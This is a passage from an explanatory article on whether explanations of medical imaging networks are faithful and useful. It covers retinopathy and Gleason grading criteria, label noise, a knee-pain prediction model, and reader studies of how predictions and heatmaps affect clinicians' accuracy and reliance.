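| B | 3, 0, 5, 2 | 0 | 1 | Severe |
| C | 25, 22, 30, 18 | 1 | 0 | Moderate |

Eyes A and B have the same grade for different reasons. Eye C has some beading and 95 haemorrhages, compared with 10 in eye B, but it gets a lower grade because one quadrant is three haemorrhages short of the threshold.

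A network could also grade A and B correctly for a reason that is not in the rule. Suppose both eyes have many hard exudates, which often accompany advanced disease. A network that learned to associate exudates with grade 3 would output "severe" for both, but would fail on a severe eye without exudates. *The Role of Different Retinal Imaging Modalities* warns against this inference, because exudates do not indicate that an eye has beading or IRMA. Training rewarded the network for outputting "severe", and that output is the same whether the network responded to haemorrhages, abnormal vessels or exudates, so it is not evidence of which one the network used.

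In practice, different signs lead to this grade in different eyes. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2018), in *Venous beading in two or more quadrants*, studied patients at an eye hospital in Guangzhou, using a dye that makes the blood vessels easier to see. Of 526 severe eyes, 53% had IRMA and only 2.1% had beading in two or more quadrants. The researchers did not count haemorrhages, but if the grading followed the rule, at least 45% of the eyes must have qualified through haemorrhages alone.

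The signs also carry different risks. After adjusting for age, sex and other factors, Chen and colleagues found that the odds of proliferative disease were about 7.5 times as high in eyes with beading, and about 2.4 times as high in eyes with IRMA. They examined each eye only once, so these figures compare different eyes rather than track changes within an eye. *The Role of Different Retinal Imaging Modalities in Predicting Progression* reports that beading and IRMA predict progression better than haemorrhages do, although they are harder to recognise. A network that relied on haemorrhages could therefore grade many severe eyes correctly but miss some of those at highest risk.

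Beading had a low TCAV score for grade 4 in Kim and colleagues' network, as the published criteria would suggest. But in the Guangzhou data, 41.3% of proliferative eyes had beading, compared with 5.9% of severe ones. A network trained on a population like that could well learn to treat beading as evidence for grade 4. A concept score that matches the criteria may therefore not match what a network would learn from the images.

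### What the training labels contain

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes a retinopathy network that a group at Google trained on more than 1.6 million photographs. For many eyes, graders had looked at three photographs centred on different parts of the retina and given the eye a single grade. The researchers attached that grade to all three photographs. This helped the network grade off-centre pictures, but it also meant that a photograph could be labelled "severe" because of abnormal vessels visible only in one of the other two. The network could reduce its error on such a photograph only by using other features in it that tend to accompany severe disease.

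The network may not need clear images of the defining signs either. An earlier version shrank each photograph to 299×299 pixels, where a microaneurysm can occupy one pixel or less, compared with about 6.8 pixels at 779×779. Accuracy improved with resolution, but hardly at all beyond about 450×450, where the same microaneurysm would cover roughly 2.3 pixels. Krause and colleagues suggest that networks need less detail than people to detect lesions. Alternatively, the network may have relied partly on other changes in the retina. Its grades are consistent with either explanation.

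The output also depends on the choice of thresholds. The network assigns a probability to each grade. A program then checks the grades in order, starting with "proliferative", then "severe", and so on down the scale, and outputs the first one whose probability passes its threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 0.05 for proliferative, 0.30 for severe and 0.55 for moderate. If the threshold is above 0.05 for "proliferative" and 0.25 for "severe", the output is "severe", although the network gives "moderate" a higher probability.

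Krause and colleagues chose thresholds that would miss few cases, which suits screening. In their test, the network graded 88 photographs as severe, including 47 of the 50 that specialists considered severe. The specialists therefore agreed with only 53% of its "severe" grades. A doctor who took "severe" in its usual clinical sense would often overestimate the damage.

### How much expert graders disagree

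These figures treat the specialists' consensus as correct. Three retina specialists graded the test photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they settled on a grade. Measured against that consensus, each specialist had initially found only 74–82% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other photographs. With a majority vote, the three found 88.1% of the cases, and they found the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. Three ophthalmologists who were not retina specialists each found 75–76%.

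A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus. The commonest causes were:

- missed microaneurysms (36%);
- artefacts, such as dust on the lens, that looked like lesions or the reverse (20%);
- disagreement over whether a mark was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage (16%).

A single dot can therefore make the difference between mild and moderate.

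The published criteria also left room for interpretation. For example, the specialists disagreed about whether a photograph of the central retina with many haemorrhages more likely showed moderate or severe disease. One such photograph does not fully cover all four quadrants, so the count that the rule requires is impossible. The specialists agreed on narrower definitions, which they considered more precise than those used in everyday practice. As a result, the researchers tested their network against a slightly different definition of "severe" from the one used in an ordinary clinic.

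The choice of reference changed how good the networks appeared. The table gives the AUC for detecting moderate or worse retinopathy.

| Network | Judged by the specialists' majority vote | Judged by their consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 299×299 pixels | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, 779×779 pixels | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final version | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The majority vote was an unreliable reference that made a real improvement look small. Measured against it, the final version was only 0.008 better than the original at the same resolution, compared with 0.026 better when measured against the consensus. For mild or worse retinopathy, higher resolution seemed to add only about 0.01 by the majority vote, but by the consensus it raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984.

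The specialists settled many of their disputes by examining particular marks to decide whether they were lesions or dust. A network that reports only "moderate" doesn't identify any marks that a doctor who disagrees could discuss in this way.

### Knee pain that the grade does not account for

A grade can also leave out information that matters to the patient. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade. The additional pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade does not measure.

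In 2021, a group of American researchers tested the second possibility by training a network to predict patients' own pain scores from their knee X-rays. The data were the same 36,369 observations that Koh and colleagues used for their knee bottleneck. The network also learned to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other signs as a secondary task, but pain was its main target. The researchers set aside 1,295 patients for the test and fitted the equation

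pain = a + b × group + c × severity,

where group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The size of b is the average gap in pain between patients of equal severity. If a measure of severity captures the physical causes of the gap, including it in the equation should make b smaller. Pain scores ran from 0 to 100.

| Measure of severity in the equation | Remaining gap, in points | Share of the gap accounted for |
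|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Kellgren-Lawrence grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's pain prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

The 95% intervals are wide (3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network), but they do not overlap. The network's finer scale does not explain its advantage. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the grades, the groups still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the gap as the grade did. The groups matched the grades for only 49% of knees, so the network had ranked the knees in a substantially different order.

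The X-rays therefore contain information about pain that the grade leaves out. Some of it may be familiar to radiologists. The grade and the 18 other signs together explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. They might have explained more, but radiologists recorded most of those signs only for people who developed arthritis.

The network's advantage over the grade, which Kellgren and Lawrence developed in white British populations, depended partly on which patients were in the training data. When the network was trained without any Black patients, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included them.

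The result does not prove that damage inside the knee causes 43% of the gap, because a network could also shrink the gap by picking up X-ray features that correlate with race but have nothing to do with pain. The researchers checked for this and found that the predictions still tracked pain within each racial group, and after they controlled for race, income and education. The predictions were therefore not based on race alone, but these checks do not show how much of the 43% came from features unrelated to pain. The predictions were also weak for individuals, explaining 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

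The researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network used. Its score predicts pain better than the Kellgren-Lawrence grade but explains less, because it has no criteria a doctor could check. The choice of measure matters because severity influences who gets a knee replacement. In a simulation that counted the same number of knees as severe under either measure, using the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%.

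### A tissue map before the referral

Networks for other diseases raise the same problem when we know only their accuracy. Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, cite one that uses MRI scans to detect Alzheimer's disease and the mild cognitive impairment that can precede it, with an AUC of 0.94. Another combines two kinds of brain scan and diagnoses Alzheimer's with 93.5% accuracy. Neither figure shows which brain changes the network responded to.

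Some systems instead include an intermediate step that doctors can inspect. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for optical coherence tomography, which uses near-infrared light to scan the retina in three dimensions. One network turns the scan into a map that assigns every point to one of 15 classes, including healthy layers, diseased tissue and artefacts. Another network receives only the map, and uses it to estimate the probability of several diagnoses and recommend urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only.

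The researchers trained the mapping network on 877 scans, in which people had outlined the tissues on about three of the 128 slices. They trained the referral network on maps of 14,884 scans. They judged the recommendations against each patient's final diagnosis, which doctors made later with information unavailable at the first visit. This is a stronger reference than a vote among people looking at the same scan. The system was wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients, while the two best of eight experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8% when they saw only the scans.

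A network trained to go straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so adding the map did not reduce accuracy. When De Fauw and colleagues tried scans from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. They could trace the errors to the mapping network because its maps showed extra layers of retina that weren't there. They retrained only that network, adding 152 scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients). With only an "urgent" or "routine" label, they would have had to compare it with the correct answer to detect an error, and they still would not have known which step had failed.

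The map explains less about the final decision. A doctor can see that the system found fluid beneath the retina, but the map does not show how the referral network's learned weights balance that fluid against everything else. Small irregularities in the map might also carry information that the tissue names do not, which would be a form of leakage. A researcher could investigate by relabeling a patch of fluid as healthy tissue and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

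The map can also show only what its 15 classes describe. Each point gets a single label, so the researchers suggest adding channels for properties that vary by degree, such as inflammation. If a diagnosis depends on something the classes leave out, a system of this kind will miss it.

### Grading prostate cancer in pathologists' terms

Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, went further by fixing in advance how signs determine the grade. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands, now using Gleason patterns 3 to 5. Tissue with a higher pattern looks less like normal glands. For the small tissue samples in this study, the Gleason score is the sum of the most common pattern and the highest one, so it ranges from 6 to 10.

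The network predicts these patterns indirectly, by giving each pixel a probability for each of a set of descriptive terms, such as "poorly formed glands". Each term belongs to one pattern, and a pattern's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its terms. Suppose a pixel gets 0.45 for poorly formed glands (pattern 4), 0.35 for solid groups of tumour cells (pattern 5) and 0.20 for comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells inside a tumour (also pattern 5). The network predicts pattern 5, which totals 0.55 against 0.45 for pattern 4. A picture of the most likely term at each pixel could therefore confuse readers, because it would show poorly formed glands where the grade is pattern 5. Because the last step is a fixed sum, training cannot adjust it to exploit leakage.

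The training data came from 1,015 tissue images, each described by three of the project's 54 pathologists. The researchers kept disagreements instead of taking a majority vote, so if two pathologists chose one term for a pixel and the third chose another, the training targets were 2/3 and 1/3. The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two areas divided by their combined size. On the Gleason patterns, the network scored 0.713, compared with 0.691 for one trained on the patterns directly. The difference is small, but predicting the terms first did not make the grading worse.

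The terms were less reliable than the grades, which suggests that experts can agree on a grade while disagreeing about the reasons for it. At least two of the three pathologists agreed on the pattern for 97.5% of the tissue pixels, on the term for 86.4%, and on the most detailed descriptions for 67.8%. Agreement on whether a term applied anywhere in an image, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.61 for individual glands and 0.145 for single cells.

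The way Mittmann and colleagues collected the descriptions probably made the patterns look more certain than they are. The pathologists saw an outlined area already labeled with a Gleason pattern and chose terms to explain that pattern. They could choose terms from another pattern if they disagreed, but all three started from the same suggestion. Some descriptions may therefore justify a grade the pathologist had already been given, much as the bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' data depended on the species.

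The network also predicted some wrong terms without affecting the grade. Its accuracy on the terms it predicted regularly ranged from 44.4% for poorly formed glands to 73.8% for individual glands, but it mostly confused terms for the same pattern. Comedonecrosis was so rare in the data that it was never the network's top prediction. Pathologists look for it when they assess a patient's risk, so the system could correctly report pattern 5 and still omit a sign the doctor needs to know about.

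Other researchers have let a network form its own risk groups and then asked people to describe them. In *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images*, five pathologists sorted groups of images without knowing the network's classification, and their order closely matched the network's. They found mostly Gleason pattern 3 in the low-risk group and patterns 4 and 5 in the high-risk group. This suggests that the new groups have a recognisable appearance, but it does not show that the network relied on the features the pathologists described, since other tissue properties could vary with those features.

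### When a stage does explain a prediction

A stage explains a network's prediction if the network predicts each criterion separately, a person can check those predictions against the image, and the criteria alone determine the stage. For eye C in the earlier example, such a system would report 25, 22, 30 and 18 haemorrhages in the four quadrants, beading in one quadrant and no IRMA, and would therefore grade the eye "moderate". A doctor who found three more haemorrhages in the last quadrant could change its count to 21, and the grade would become "severe". The doctor would also know that the system had not used exudates to get from the criteria to the grade.

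Predicting the criteria separately is harder for a network than predicting the grade, because any one of the 4-2-1 signs is enough for a severe grade and false alarms add up. If each sign's detector wrongly fires on 5% of healthy eyes, and the errors are independent, the rule will call 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of healthy eyes severe. A network trained on the grade alone can learn to give such weak evidence less weight, which may be one reason these networks are often more accurate.

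Checking the criteria requires images that show them. A single photograph of the central retina is not enough to confirm a count in all four quadrants. Experts must also agree on what they see, and they often disagree about rare signs such as single tumour cells. Since a network can report the right sign for the wrong reason, someone should also test whether its report depends on that sign in the image. Digitally removing a haemorrhage should lower the count by one, while adding a hospital logo, as Mollapour and colleagues did, should change nothing.

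The criteria determine the stage only if the last step applies a published rule, such as the 4-2-1 rule or the Gleason sum, to the same values that the doctor sees. The Kellgren-Lawrence grade has no agreed rule of this kind, so developers would have to choose one of the descriptions in use, specify how much narrowing or bone growth each grade requires, and publish that rule with the network.

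## Doctors reading scans with predicted grades and heatmaps

A doctor who sees a network's predicted grade can accept it, reject it or look at the image again. Developers often add heatmaps or concept scores to help the doctor decide, and reader studies test whether these additions help. In these studies, doctors assess scans with and without the network's help, and researchers compare their answers with a reference diagnosis.

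Reader studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is a doctor's attitude to the network, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is how often the doctor's answer matches the network's, and accuracy is how often it matches the reference. Error detection is how often the doctor is right when the network is wrong.

Suppose a network is right on 80 of 100 scans. A doctor working alone is right on 75, including 10 of the 20 that the network gets wrong. If seeing explanations leads the doctor to copy every prediction, the doctor's agreement with the network reaches 100% and the doctor's accuracy rises to 80%, but the doctor no longer catches any of the network's errors.

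### Grading retinal photographs

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 retinal photographs on the five-step international scale. Five were general ophthalmologists, four were retina specialists and one was a retina fellow. They graded some photographs unaided, some with a bar chart of the network's scores for the five grades, and some with both the chart and an integrated-gradients heatmap.

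The table gives their results for moderate or worse retinopathy as sensitivity (the share of cases they caught) and specificity (the share of other photographs they correctly cleared). The last column comes from *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the experiment based on nine readers and 1,804 photographs.

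| Help given | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exact grade correct, eyes with retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% | 47.5% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% | 56.9% |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% | 61.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the predicted grades. The heatmap added another 4.6 percentage points on eyes with retinopathy, but each figure in that column has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Taly and colleagues found that the heatmap was most useful when the photograph was poor, when the network was unsure about a diseased eye, or when an eye with proliferative disease had signs that readers often miss, such as laser scars.

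On eyes without retinopathy, grades plus heatmap made the readers less accurate (P = 0.006). A likely reason is that a healthy retina has no lesions to highlight, so any bright area on the heatmap marks normal tissue, which a reader may mistake for a lesion. Even a small loss of accuracy on healthy eyes matters in screening, where most eyes are healthy. If a heatmap raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on 300 diseased eyes and lowered it by 2 points on 700 healthy ones, it would correct about 14 grades and introduce 14 errors. Sayres and colleagues concluded that for most cases the heatmap added no benefit beyond the grades.

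Their study measured accuracy, time and the readers' confidence in their own grades, which is different from trust in the network. Readers were more confident and took longer with either kind of help, but the extra time shrank with practice, most sharply for the heatmap.

With the network's help, general ophthalmologists only matched its accuracy, while retina specialists began to exceed it, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The general ophthalmologists could have matched the network just by copying its grades, but the specialists must have corrected some of its mistakes to exceed its accuracy.

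The bar chart may have made such corrections easier. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes an eye with moderate disease for which the network gave its highest score to "no retinopathy" but also gave some weight to "moderate". Two of the three doctors who graded the photograph unaided saw no disease, while all three who saw the scores, without a heatmap, graded it correctly. The uncertainty in the scores apparently led these doctors to look more closely.

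In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy for early diabetic retinopathy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a version of BagNet, a network whose heatmap is part of its calculation. Six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors, looked for any sign of retinopathy in 60 photographs under each of three conditions. They worked unaided, with the network's answer and confidence, or with the answer, confidence and up to 12 boxes around the strongest evidence.

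Djoumessi and colleagues report that their system improved doctors' accuracy on mild cases by 17.5% and made screening about 25% faster. On photographs with marked lesions, 96% of the boxes the system highlighted contained one. These boxes can save a doctor from searching the whole retina for a microaneurysm. The researchers chose photographs so that the network was right on exactly 75%, compared with its usual 90.6%, which made the test harder than routine screening. But the accuracy gain alone doesn't show how many of the network's errors the doctors caught.

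### Advice from deliberately biased models

In 2023, a University of Michigan group led by Sarah Jabbour tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty network. The group had 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at the chest X-rays, and judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heatmaps with the predictions.

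Each participant saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

Without predictions, the participants were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

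| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models. The 95% interval for this benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or done slight harm, but they are unlikely to have recovered the whole loss.

The experiment measured accuracy and, because the researchers knew which predictions were biased, also tested whether clinicians could detect the model's errors. The heatmaps showed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. "The clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating," Jabbour said. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, recognize that bone density could reveal age, and conclude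 that the model was using age to predict pneumonia.

Wrong advice can cause even more harm when it comes without an explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

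### What five gastroenterologists thought of concept explanations

Concept-based methods might avoid the problem with the bone heatmap because they name what the network responded to as well as showing where. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), five experienced gastroenterologists, all familiar with machine learning, judged several kinds of explanation. The network classified images from inside the digestive tract as "normal" or "abnormal", with polyps and inflammation counted as abnormal, and was right on 88% of an external test set.

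The gastroenterologists saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, TCAV scores for the concepts "polyp" and "instrument", charts that grouped images by the features the network had relied on, and heatmaps from concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP makes a separate heatmap for each unit, showing where that unit's feature contributed to the prediction.

Three of the five doctors liked the Grad-CAM heatmaps and found them easy to read. Three disliked the CRP heatmaps, mainly because they contained too much information to use during a procedure, although one doctor valued the extra detail. Three liked the TCAV scores, partly because the scores matched what they expected. Some participants found the charts hard to read but recognised most of the groups as particular findings or parts of the body. One didn't want any explanations during procedures and thought they would be more useful to scientists.

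TCAV's explanations were the most popular, but they did not reveal a shortcut that could make the network miss disease. TCAV found that "polyp" mattered and "instrument" did not, which made medical sense because doctors use instruments on healthy and diseased patients alike. The CRP heatmaps, however, suggested that the network treated instruments as evidence for "normal". To check, Storås and colleagues pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.3% on abnormal images and rose from 94.9% to 96.7% on normal ones, as expected if instruments pushed the network towards "normal".

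The study measured opinions of the explanations. The gastroenterologists did not diagnose anyone with the network's help, so the study provides no evidence about agreement, accuracy or error detection.

### Trust and agreement can move separately

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured all of these outcomes in one group of nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar, who estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked unaided, then with a network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation that matched parts of the image to similar parts of training images.

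The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and 14.3 with the explanations, but the last improvement could easily be due to chance (P = 0.6). Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may also have helped. The network alone was wrong by 9.4 days on average, so most people would have done better by copying it. Sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye, which may have made them more willing to take advice.

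To measure how far the network influenced each person, the researchers calculated

weight of advice = (first estimate − new estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate).

If someone first says 200 days, the network says 220 and the person changes to 215, the result is (−15)/(−20) = 0.75. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means full acceptance of the network's estimate. The average was 0.65 with the estimates alone and 0.71 with explanations. Self-reported trust fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Neither change was statistically significant.

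A high weight of advice is good only if the advice is better than the person's own estimate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore counted reliance as appropriate when someone moved towards a network estimate closer to the truth than their first guess, or did not move towards one further away. Appropriate reliance was higher with explanations, at 69.2% of cases compared with 65.8% without, but this difference could again be due to chance.

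Individual results varied widely around these averages. The explanations reduced one participant's error by 7.1 days and increased another's by 4.6 days, and four of the ten participants did worse with them. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

### Do some kinds of explanation work better?

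*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 reader studies and surveys, about two-thirds of which involved ten clinicians or fewer. The table gives some of the results it reports.

| Participants | Explanation | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad heatmaps | Accuracy | 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with predictions, 88.5% with heatmaps too |
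| 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer | Increasingly detailed, including maps of the tumour | Trust and accuracy | No change in trust; lower accuracy than with the simplest display |
| 45 emergency physicians | Grad-CAM heatmaps | Changes in diagnosis | No change |
| 92 radiologists | Hand-made heatmaps, with or without numerical details | Error detection | No less reliance on wrong suggestions |
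| 16 clinicians | Similar past cases | Accuracy | Rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| 118 non-experts | Altered images that would change the prediction, compared with LIME and another heatmap method | Trust and satisfaction | Higher with altered images |

Heatmaps often improved doctors' opinions of a system but rarely improved their diagnoses more than the prediction alone did. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of a heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

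Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples or concepts more promising, and they may be right, but the evidence is weak. The largest study in favour of examples tested people without medical expertise. The review also reports that the five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to gradient-based ones, but their answers were split. One chose Grad-CAM, one chose concept-based charts, one would choose between Grad-CAM and CRP depending on the task, one wanted a combination, and one wanted none. In another small study, concept scores and typical examples made clinicians more confident in both the network's correct predictions and its wrong ones.

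In the review, explanations had a positive effect in 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions, but in only two of the six that tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions. Those two studies used designs that made clinicians compare alternatives, one by presenting similar cases and the other by giving evidence for and against a diagnosis.

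*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a more encouraging experiment from outside this group, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links highly reassuring explanations to over-reliance.

### Why faithfulness and usefulness come apart

A doctor can't tell from even a faithful explanation whether the prediction is correct. If a network mistakes a speck of dust for a microaneurysm, a faithful heatmap will highlight the speck, and a doctor who makes the same mistake will find the heatmap convincing. This may be one reason Chapagai and colleagues found that, for chest X-rays, the network's confidence and the location of the highlighted areas together predicted its errors almost no better than confidence alone.

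Faithful explanations can also lower trust in a network that is right. One of the gastroenterologists pointed out that networks may not read images as doctors do, so a heatmap that highlights an unexpected area could make a doctor doubt a correct answer. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), clinicians complained that heatmaps of muscle scans were too broad and often highlighted the wrong areas. Five of the seven fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Their distrust was justified if the network used those areas for no good medical reason, but a questionnaire about trust can't establish whether it did.

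An unfaithful explanation can raise trust because it looks sensible. For example, a program could outline every dark spot in a retinal photograph and present the result as the network's heatmap. Most of the spots in a diseased eye would be haemorrhages or microaneurysms, so the heatmap would look plausible even if the network had relied on the camera's colour balance. It might also make doctors more accurate by pointing out lesions they would otherwise miss. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg warned against judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people.

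A reader study could test for this by giving some doctors the network's own heatmaps and others the output of a separate lesion finder, with the same predictions for both groups. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would not depend on the heatmaps' faithfulness to the network. The study could also include wrong predictions caused by a known shortcut, to test whether the network's own heatmaps helped doctors catch errors that the lesion finder's output concealed. The heatmaps could only help in this way if doctors looked at them when the predictions were wrong. In an eye-tracking study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.
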